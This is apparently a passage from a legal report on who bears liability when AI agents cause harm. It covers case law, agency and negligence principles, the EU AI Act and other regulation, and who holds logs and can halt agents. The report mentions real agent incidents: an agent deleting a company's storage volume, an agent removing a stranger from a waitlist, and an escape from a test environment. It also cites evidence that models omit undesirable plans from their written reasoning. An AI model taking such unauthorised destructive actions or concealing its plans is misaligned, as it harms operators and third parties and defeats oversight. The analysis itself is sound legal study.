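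In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

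The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find both that the chatbot was wrong and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep it accurate. The tribunal needed little evidence of carelessness, since Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked and could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. An operator with records of careful testing might do better. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

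Moffatt's loss was purely financial, which would defeat many negligence claims. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception in Canada and, within limits, in the United States, because it protects people who reasonably rely on careless statements in business dealings. The supplier could also try to claim negligent misrepresentation, arguing that the agent's message misinformed it about what the operator wanted.

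The decision carries little weight as precedent. It did not come from a court, as Business Law Today points out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot in the case also only gave information, whereas an agent can place an order itself.

American contract law had rules for automated orders long before today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Such a program can form a contract even if nobody knew of its actions or read the terms. The official commentary compares these programs to tools, whose users are generally responsible for the results. The federal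 E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Agency law can help decide whether the person or business running the agent is liable. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the operator authorized the agent's conduct, and describes three ways to show authorization. Actual authority can come from a command, a permission setting, or repeatedly letting the agent do similar tasks. Apparent authority exists when the operator's actions lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Ratification happens when the operator knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act. For instance, if Andrew had kept the waitlist place after learning how his agent got it, the stranger could argue that he had ratified the removal.

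Suppose the wrong instruction to the supplier was an order for $40,000 of custom-printed packaging. The operator had only asked for a tidier customer list, so actual authority is doubtful. But it had given the agent a login for placing orders, and the supplier could not tell the agent's order from one the owner had typed. This gives the supplier a good argument for apparent authority. If that argument succeeds, the supplier can claim under the contract without proving that anyone was careless. If the instruction was to scrap stock the supplier was holding, there is no price to claim, and the supplier probably has to rely on negligence.

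The argument also weakens if the order was obviously wrong. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that a trading program had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. The exchange could not cancel them as a mistake, because the program's author had not known that anyone trading at that price would be mistaken. That test suits an AI model less well than a program that follows fixed rules, because nobody decided in advance what the model would do at that price. A 2024 United Nations model law, which has force only in countries that enact it, attributes an automated action to the person using the system. However, the other side cannot rely on the action if it knew or should have known that this person could not reasonably have expected it.

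Consumers get limited help from UETA, which lets an individual undo their own error in dealing with a company's program if the program gave them no chance to correct it. That protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but it does not clearly protect one whose own agent makes the same mistake.

None of this depends much on where the agent runs, since the supplier sees the same login and the same order in every arrangement.

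### The agent as an employee

If vicarious liability covered agents as it covers employees, the supplier would not have to examine the operator's settings at all.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and software can't be negligent because it owes nobody a duty of care. A court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. A human assistant who deleted a customer list when told to tidy it probably would have been. But courts have no established rule for making that substitution, and it would amount to a new form of strict liability for operators.

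It is also unclear whether an operator has enough control over an agent to count as its employer. Under the Restatement of agency law, an employer controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the employee's work. In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on AI hiring tools, Chang (2026) stresses that the right is enough even if the employer rarely uses it. An operator can normally stop an agent or restrict what it may do, but some courts require much more intrusive control over an employee than over other kinds of representative. Someone who runs the harness locally and can rewrite its instructions comes closer to that standard than someone using a hosted agent.

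Employers are also not liable when an employee acts for purposes of their own. An engineer who deletes the wrong database while fixing a login problem, as PocketOS's agent did, is still doing the job. An agent has no purposes of its own that the law recognizes, so almost anything it did would count as part of the job. Its operator would therefore be liable for more than an ordinary employer is.

A temporary worker from an agency may be a closer comparison than a permanent employee, because the provider trains the agent and the operator directs it. In the English case *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting, broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory. The Court of Appeal held both the company that employed the mate and the company whose fitter was directing the work vicariously liable, because both could have stopped him. On that reasoning, a provider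 that hosts the agent and sets its limits would share liability with the operator, while an operator running everything locally would bear it alone. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but vicarious liability still requires a human wrongdoer.

Ordinary vicarious liability already covers employees who work with agents. If the small business's bookkeeper carelessly gave the agent the supplier's login, the business would be liable for the mistake. A company rule against using agents would not necessarily protect it, since employees who break a rule while doing their work are usually acting in the course of employment. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organizations now have staff using agents without approval. They argue that directors ought to know about the resulting risks even if they don't know about the agents.

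### Permissions, credentials, supervision and backups

Operators can also be liable for their own negligence, which a court can find without deciding what an agent is. The supplier would have to show that a reasonable business would have set up or supervised the agent differently. AB 316 prevents a California operator from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously.

From the supplier's point of view, the operator's worst decision in the customer-list example was leaving the agent signed in to the ordering system. The agent didn't need that access to tidy a list, and signing it out would have taken almost no effort. The permission to delete records is easier to defend, because removing duplicates is part of tidying. Even so, the operator could have had the agent mark records for deletion, then checked them before they were deleted.

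A backup would have saved the operator most of its $60,000 but would not have helped the supplier. Failing to keep a backup mainly weakens the operator's own claims against others, since courts can reduce damages when the claimant contributed to the loss. If the operator stores other people's data, it also fails them by not keeping a backup. PocketOS's customers, for example, could have asked why its founder could not find a recent backup of their bookings.

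Even a clearly careless operator may not have to pay, because the supplier's loss is purely financial and the economic-loss rule can protect the operator as it does the agent's makers. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a negligence claim between parties to a contract, leaving the claimant with only what the contract provided. The supplier may therefore gain more by showing that the order bound the operator than by proving carelessness.

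### What an operator can foresee

An operator will often say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how no one can be held responsible when a user sets a lawful goal, the agent pursues it by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and neither the user nor the developer could have foreseen the act. Krook is writing about criminal law, which usually requires intent or at least recklessness. Negligence law is less likely to leave no one responsible, because a reasonable person need only have foreseen the kind of harm, not the specific act.

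Blycha and colleagues argue that, because of published incidents, operators know or ought to know that agents can take unauthorized and irreversible actions, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. They cite *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. Similarly, no one could have predicted that a credential mismatch would lead PocketOS's agent to delete a storage volume, but a business that leaves a powerful token within an agent's reach today can foresee the loss of live data.

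Whether the operator could have foreseen the harm depends on how broadly a court describes it. A description as broad as "agents cause damage" would make every accident foreseeable, while hardly anyone could have foreseen before August 2026 that "an agent removes a stranger from a gym waitlist". A sensible description falls between these and refers to the access the operator gave, for example that an agent may delete records it is able to delete, or send orders through an account it is signed in to. Both losses in the customer-list example fit a description like this.

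Foreseeing a harm does not oblige the operator to take every possible precaution against it. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible director could not authorize an agent like this without limits on its authority and a way for the company to revoke it. They are promoting a technical system that does this, but their conclusion is reasonable for a business's live systems. It is harder to apply to a household, because a reasonable consumer does not read incident reports.

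### Two consumers and a club's records

Suppose two volunteers at a sports club each ask an agent to clear old files out of a folder they share with the club. One uses a hosted agent with its default settings. The other has installed an agent on a laptop that syncs the folder, given the agent access to the whole disk and turned off confirmations. Each agent deletes the membership records, which the club pays $3,000 to rebuild.

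| Choice | Hosted agent, default settings | Local agent, full disk access, no confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whatever the club's folder allows | Every file on the laptop |
| Credentials | The login entered for the task | Any login saved on the laptop |
| Supervision | The provider's usual confirmations | None before a command runs |
| Backup | Same question for both: did anyone keep a second copy? | Same |

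The club would struggle to say what the first volunteer should have done differently. It could argue that the volunteer gave a vague instruction or, more convincingly, approved a deletion without reading the request. If the default settings never required the agent to ask for approval, the club's complaint is about the provider's design.

The second volunteer changed the settings, and so knowingly made several choices that a court could call careless. Krook would make it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's guardrails, and in a negligence claim, doing so knowingly is strong evidence that the user recognized and accepted the danger. But the club must also show that each choice it relies on contributed to the loss. Full disk access matters a great deal if the volunteer named a different folder and the agent deleted files in the club's, but not if the agent deleted files only in the folder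 it was told to clean. Turning off confirmations matters only if the volunteer would have read the request and refused it.

Running an agent locally is not careless in itself. A local agent working in a sandbox on a copy of the folder is safer for the club than a hosted one with permission to empty the original. But the local user makes more of the decisions that can be careful or careless, and so has more decisions to defend. Burgess otherwise holds the agent's owner responsible, but accepts that negligent policies by whoever offers or accepts a service could shift the blame.

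### Mobley v. Workday

An operator's liability does not release the company that supplied the software. The main American authority is a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and all of them rejected him. One application, submitted at 12:55 a.m., was rejected within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

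Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, as agency law uses the term. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. It did not matter that software did the work. According to Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday*, the court accepted that spreadsheets and email programs are not agents, because nobody has delegated responsibility to them.

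Lin also wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring, so the customer and the vendor may both be liable. To show why vendor liability was needed, she imagined a vendor that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

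A legal agent must be subject to its principal's control, but Workday's customers cannot inspect its decision rules. Chang argues that they still have enough control because they can switch features off, audit the results, override individual decisions or end the contract. Most people who use a hosted agent can do at least some of this, so a provider whose product makes decisions for a business could be that business's legal agent too. The argument does not work for a fully local agent, because the company that published the model does nothing for the operator after the download, so the operator has delegated nothing to it.

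*Mobley* would not help the supplier much, because it depends on statutes that extend an employer's duties to its agents. No such statute covers deleted lists or mistaken orders. Under general agency law, a legal agent is liable to outsiders for its own wrongs, so the supplier would still have to prove that the provider was negligent and show that the economic-loss rule does not bar the claim. Neither the operator nor the provider, though, could defeat the supplier's claim just by blaming the other.

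No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including some under California law, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Workday says the claims are false and its tools do not make hiring decisions.

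Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse to certify broader classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If Lin agrees, whether a vendor counts as an agent could depend on how much each customer leaves to the software. Operators of AI agents differ at least as much in how much they delegate. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

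## What do AI-specific rules require of providers and operators?

Regulation imposes duties before anyone suffers a loss, unlike negligence and product liability. The most extensive AI regulation is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent is normally an "AI system" containing a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

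If the business in the customer-list example were in Europe, it would have very few duties under the Act, whether its agent was hosted or run locally. If it used the same agent to rank job applicants, it would have many more duties, and that choice would matter a good deal.

### Provider, deployer and model provider

The definitions are in the amended text of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider of a general-purpose AI model supplies a model that can do many kinds of task and that others can build into their own systems. (The Act also uses "operator" for all of these parties, as well as importers and distributors.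 Here the word keeps its narrower meaning of whoever runs the agent.)

One company may be both provider and deployer, as Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* points out. For a business operator, the four arrangements fit the roles roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | Provider of the AI system | Provider of the model | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
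| Hosted (ChatGPT Work's cloud browser) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Operator |
| Split (Claude Code in a local session) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Operator |
| Rented cloud (OpenClaw on Amazon Lightsail) | Unclear; possibly the operator | Whichever company made the model chosen on Bedrock | Operator |
| Fully local (OpenClaw with Qwen3.6) | Unclear; possibly the operator | Alibaba | Operator |

The first two rows are identical because the definitions depend on who supplies a system and under whose name, not on whose computer runs it. Moving the servers abroad also makes little difference, because the Act covers foreign providers that sell into the EU, and foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used there.

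The provider is harder to identify in the OpenClaw rows. Putting a system on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which may not cover the foundation behind OpenClaw because it sells nothing. But a company can also become a provider by putting a system into service for its own use. A business that combines OpenClaw with a model, writes the instructions and runs the result under its own name could therefore be both provider and deployer. A business that installs OpenClaw unchanged could argue that it isn't a provider because it developed nothing.

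AWS's role is also uncertain. According to Mishcon de Reya, hosting services fall outside the Act, but AWS offers a server with OpenClaw already installed, which looks more like distributing an AI system than renting out a blank machine.

### Duties that already apply

For most agents, the heaviest current duties fall on the model provider. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Commission may consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether the model belongs in this group.

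The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. The Act excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI might argue that this exclusion covers its July tests, but Hugging Face's systems were real. Whether an accidental escape from a test environment counts as real-world testing is an open question.

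Providers must also design agents that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

A business deployer's main general duty is to support its staff's AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must still take measures suited to their employees' knowledge and to how they use the AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The customer-list business could probably comply by teaching its staff what the agent can access and when to check its work.

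The amendment also affects which authority investigates. If one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the agent and its model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the agent. This rule should cover ChatGPT Work and Claude Code. National authorities supervise most businesses that use agents, as well as any agent that a startup builds on another company's model. An accident with the startup's agent could therefore involve a national authority for the agent and the Commission for the model.

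### High-risk uses and the new dates

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or access to education. The second is when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. An agent that tidies a customer list fits neither case.

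Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, prepare technical documentation, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

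These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. As of October 2026, only one standard was ready, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

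A high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. A downloaded agent that nobody alters could keep this exemption for years, while a hosted agent that its provider redesigns every few months would soon lose it. The rule spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to delay improvements.

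A general-purpose agent can be high-risk even if it isn't sold for a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) start from the provider's own description of the product. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests the opposite. On this reading, a company couldn't advertise an agent that "handles all your admin", show it sorting CVs, and then rely on small print that forbids using it for recruitment. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not bind a court.

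### Personal use and free software

The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity". A European who asked an agent to book a gym class, as Andrew did in Australia, would have no deployer duties, though the provider's duties would remain. This would be true even if the agent ran on the user's own laptop with every safeguard switched off.

The exclusion depends on the activity, so a freelancer who uses a consumer plan to sort client records is still a deployer. A volunteer who uses an agent to clear out a sports club's files is a borderline case, since the work is unpaid but not obviously personal. The club could itself be a deployer if it had authorized the agent. The exclusion only removes duties under the Act, so the volunteer could still face a negligence claim.

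The Act also exempts most AI systems whose licence is free and open-source. The exemption does not cover a system that someone supplies or starts using for a high-risk purpose, one that the Act prohibits, or one to which its transparency rules apply. OpenClaw's developers therefore have few obligations under the Act while people use it for ordinary errands. A business that puts OpenClaw into service to rank job applicants cannot rely on the exemption.

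A separate exemption lets providers of open-weight models skip some of the documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A restrictive licence can also disqualify a model, as it can under the PLD's exclusion for free software.

The July amendment contains a more direct example of a duty that varies with control. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and from 2 December 2026 it requires providers of other image systems to take reasonable measures against such use. A provider that keeps control through a website or platform may be expected to track and report misuse. When somebody gets round the safeguards, the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. The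 same approach would suit agents that cause other kinds of damage, such as deleted data, because companies that can still intervene would have to do more.

### How an operator becomes a provider

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

The rebranding rule mainly affects companies that resell agents. If a startup sells another company's recruitment agent under its own brand, regulators can treat the startup as the provider, although the two companies may divide the work differently by contract.

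A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its purpose. Suppose a recruitment agent asks a manager to confirm every rejection, and a business running it locally rewrites the harness to remove that step. This affects human oversight, so the business has probably become the provider. If the maker had offered a switch to turn off confirmation and covered it in its original assessment, using the switch would not be a substantial modification. As under the PLD, the customer of a hosted agent is much less likely to take on a provider's duties this way.

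Agents that change as they work make the rule harder to apply. An agent that stores memories may behave differently after six months even if nobody has edited its code. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that it is difficult to distinguish expected adaptation from substantial modification, and concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. It recommends that providers begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. That is good advice for a recruitment product with a fixed set of tools, but such an inventory is nearly impossible for the maker of a general harness that each user connects to different accounts.

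An ordinary business can most easily become a provider by changing an agent's purpose. If the customer-list business uses its agent to rank job applicants, whether it becomes a provider depends on how the agent's original provider described the product. If the agent was marketed broadly, it was already high-risk under the draft guidelines, so the business is only a deployer. If the original provider clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the business has arguably changed the purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these situations.

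A small business could hardly meet a provider's obligations for a hosted agent, because it would have to document a model and a harness it cannot inspect. The original provider must normally give the business, as the new provider, the information it needs, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. In practice the business would have to stop using the agent for recruitment. A business that runs everything locally can examine the harness and test a fixed version of the model, but it would still know little about how the model was trained.

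Retraining a downloaded model can also make someone the provider of a new general-purpose model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission has addressed how duties shift in such cases. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating someone as a new provider if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which almost no small business would approach.

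### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

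The January version recommends that a person approve irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. If the customer-list business had followed this advice, someone would have had a chance to save the list.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework is addressed to every organization that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built them or uses someone else's. A business is therefore expected to limit the permissions of hosted and local agents alike, though it may have to use the provider's settings to limit a hosted one. The framework creates no new right to compensation, so the accountability Conventus Law describes has to come from ordinary law, such as contract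 and negligence.

### China, the UK and California

China's binding measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and they exclude organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They would therefore normally cover the provider of a public hosted agent but not a company that runs an agent internally on its own machines.

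In February 2026, China's industry ministry also warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw, a locally installed agent, could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. It advised organizations to check whether their installations were reachable from the internet and to tighten access controls, but it did not ban the agent.

The UK relies mostly on existing law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. A business is responsible for such an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, but businesses must comply with the consumer law it is based on.

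California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It imposes no duties on a business that only runs an agent. Another California law, AB 316, covers such a business but sets no safety duties.

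| Measure | Binding? | Main addressees | Does the place of execution change the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Providers, deployers, model providers | Not directly, but local operators can more easily become providers |
| Singapore's agentic framework | No | Organizations deploying agents | No, though the available controls differ |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Yes | Providers of services to the public | Indirectly; purely internal use is excluded |
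| China's OpenClaw warning | No | Users of OpenClaw | Yes, it concerns copies that users install and configure |
| UK guidance on agents and consumers | No, but it explains binding law | Businesses dealing with consumers | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of the most advanced models | No |

### Fines, and what a breach proves

A provider or deployer that breaks its duties under the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). None of that money goes to the victim. The supplier in the customer-list example could complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority could not order anyone to pay the supplier $40,000. Penalties under SB 53 likewise go to the state. The UK is a partial exception, because the Competition and Markets Authority can order a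 business to compensate consumers as well as fine it, but this wouldn't help the supplier because it is not a consumer.

A breach may still help a victim sue. Under the PLD, breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, though that does not help a business such as the supplier. Separately from its general rule on negligence, German law allows compensation when someone breaks a law intended to protect the claimant's interests, which can include financial ones. It is difficult to show that the AI Act is such a law. Its stated purposes include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and the price of a mistaken order is none of these. A job applicant whom an unlawful recruitment agent rejected because of her ethnicity would have a much better argument.

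California courts apply a similar test. They presume carelessness if the defendant broke a law, the breach injured a person or damaged property, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm to people like the claimant. The supplier would not meet the second condition, because it lost only money. SB 53 would also be a poor basis for its claim, because the law mainly covers catastrophes that kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars of damage.

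The claimant must also show that the breach caused the loss. Suppose the customer-list business had breached the literacy duty by giving its staff no AI training. The supplier would have to show that a trained employee would have signed the agent out of the ordering system. That is plausible if the training would have covered permissions, but not if it would have covered only how to write better prompts.

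Blycha and colleagues instead use the Act as evidence of what companies should foresee. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which supports the argument that a careful company expects people to misuse agents. But this duty covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a claimant can at most cite it as a sign of what careful providers are preparing to do.

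Obeying the rules is not a complete defence, because courts usually treat regulation as a minimum. This matters for agents because many of their ordinary uses are not high-risk. A business could meet all its duties under the Act and still be careless for leaving an agent signed in to a supplier's ordering system.

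## Who holds the records, and who can stop the agent?

To prove that a business was careless or that an agent was defective, a claimant has to find out what the agent did and why. Where the agent ran largely determines who has that information, who could have stopped the agent, and who can keep it from doing the same thing again.

### The records one deletion leaves

In the customer-list example, the deletion could leave records of the prompt, the model's output, the tool call (the command the harness sent to the database), any approval, the login used and what the database received.

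The Coalition for Secure AI says an agent's telemetry (its automatic activity records) should include the agent's identity and session, tool calls with their parameters, the model's reasoning where available, messages between agents, human overrides, and attempts to cross a boundary. Its list has no separate entry for the credential used or for ordinary approvals. Both matter after an accident. PocketOS's dispute with Railway, for example, was largely about one credential, a token.

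| Record | Hosted | Split | Rented cloud | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and model outputs | Provider; operator sees the conversation | Operator's machine; provider receives them | Operator's server; Amazon Bedrock receives them | Operator's machine |
| Tool calls and approvals | Provider | Operator's machine; provider receives what the harness sends | Operator's server | Operator's machine |
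| Login or token used | Provider's remote browser | Operator's machine | Operator's server | Operator's machine |
| Commands received | Target system's owner | Target system's owner | Target system's owner | Target system's owner |

The table shows where records would normally be, if anyone kept them. When an agent runs fully locally, the operator holds nearly all the evidence. This helps an operator investigating its own loss, but it is a problem for a supplier that wants to sue the operator, because the operator could alter that evidence. The supplier's own log is harder for others to change, but it shows only that an order came from the operator's login, not whether a person or an agent sent it.

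One party's records are rarely enough to explain an accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes into system factors (such as training and the harness), contextual factors (such as the wording of the task and the available tools), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). For the deleted list, the provider's test results might show a tendency to delete too much, while the prompt and permissions would show what the operator contributed. The model's written reasoning might show how it interpreted "tidy", but the paper cites evidence that some training methods lead models to leave undesirable plans out of that reasoning.

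General-purpose public incident databases rarely capture how a failure happened. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 487 records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry*. In 336 of the records, an agent built on generative AI took an action, and 81 of those (24 percent) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects how they built the collection and does not measure the risk of using an agent.

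### How long the records last

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum log retention period only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Data protection law can change the retention period.

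Where the agent runs matters because of the condition about control. With a hosted recruitment agent, the provider would keep most of the logs, and with a fully local one the deployer would. If the agent runs partly on each party's systems, each would keep its own logs, so an investigator might have to match two sets of records.

These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, like the Act's other high-risk duties. For ordinary agents, the retention period depends mainly on the holder's policy and settings. The Coalition for Secure AI expects the organization using the agent to decide whether session logs need a retention schedule, and the platform provider to supply the controls. A small business may not look for the retention setting until after it has lost its data.

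Even six months may be too short a time to keep logs. A claimant under the PLD generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and a provider could lawfully delete its logs before the claimant sues. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that logs may need to be kept long after the agent is gone, because some of its effects may appear only later. But somebody would then have to store a detailed account of people's work and private lives, which is a good reason to keep some records longer than others.

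### Getting records from someone else

In a US lawsuit, the supplier could demand the operator's prompts, settings and logs through discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. It could also subpoena a provider it had not sued. But the Stored Communications Act generally stops email and messaging companies from giving the contents of customers' messages to civil litigants without consent, and a model provider might argue that the Act covers agent sessions too. In that case, the supplier would do better to get the records through the operator.

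As soon as possible, a claimant should ask everyone likely to hold records to preserve them. A US company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must generally keep relevant evidence, but a provider that has never heard of the supplier has no reason to expect one. A court can also order a company to keep records. In May 2025, in copyright litigation involving the New York Times, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

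In the EU, individuals can, without suing, ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, so a consumer could request their own prompts. The supplier is a business, so it cannot use that right to get a copy of the operator's session. The PLD's disclosure rules do not help it either, because its claim is purely financial.

### Suspending, patching and recalling

The ability to stop an agent is divided in much the same way as the records:

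| Action | Hosted | Split | Rented cloud | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account or revoke the key to the model | Provider | Provider | AWS | No provider can |
| Stop the computer running the commands | Provider | Operator | Operator or AWS | Operator |
| Update the harness | Provider, directly | Provider releases the update; operator's machine must install it | Developers release the update; operator installs it | Developers release the update; operator installs it |
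| Withdraw the model | Provider | Provider | AWS can stop supplying it | Publisher can end its own downloads; existing copies still work |

In every arrangement, the operator or the target system's owner can also cancel the login the agent is using. This is often the best emergency measure, because it works even if nobody knows where the agent is running.

The provider of a split agent can refuse the next request to the model, which stops the model from choosing further steps. But this will not stop a program that an earlier command started on the operator's machine, and the provider may not know that the program is still running, because it sees only what the harness sends back. Refusing the request may not stop the agent either, since OpenClaw can switch to another model when a provider returns an error. A sudden cutoff can also cause damage, for example if the agent has deleted the old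 customer list but not yet saved the new one.

Nobody can recall downloaded weights. Even if a publisher takes down its download page, copies on users' computers will keep working, and other websites may still offer the old file. Only the operator can then stop the agent, and the operator may not have seen any warning.

The Coalition for Secure AI holds application developers responsible for building a way to interrupt an agent. For agents that work largely on their own, it also recommends testing the off switch monthly or after each deployment. Its example plan has five levels, from automated guidance to an emergency shutdown, and allows about ten seconds for an "immediate halt" after a safety violation. PocketOS's agent took nine seconds to delete the storage volume. For fast and irreversible actions, a confirmation step or a delay in the target system protects better than an off switch.

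The power to stop an agent is also useless to a provider that does not know anything is wrong, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face attack showed. Once a provider knows, failing to stop the agent may be negligent.

Target systems could protect themselves better if they could recognize agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that tool providers could restrict their services to agents with identifiers. That depends on agents identifying themselves, and Perplexity chose not to have Comet identify itself on Amazon.

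### Six agents and twenty researchers

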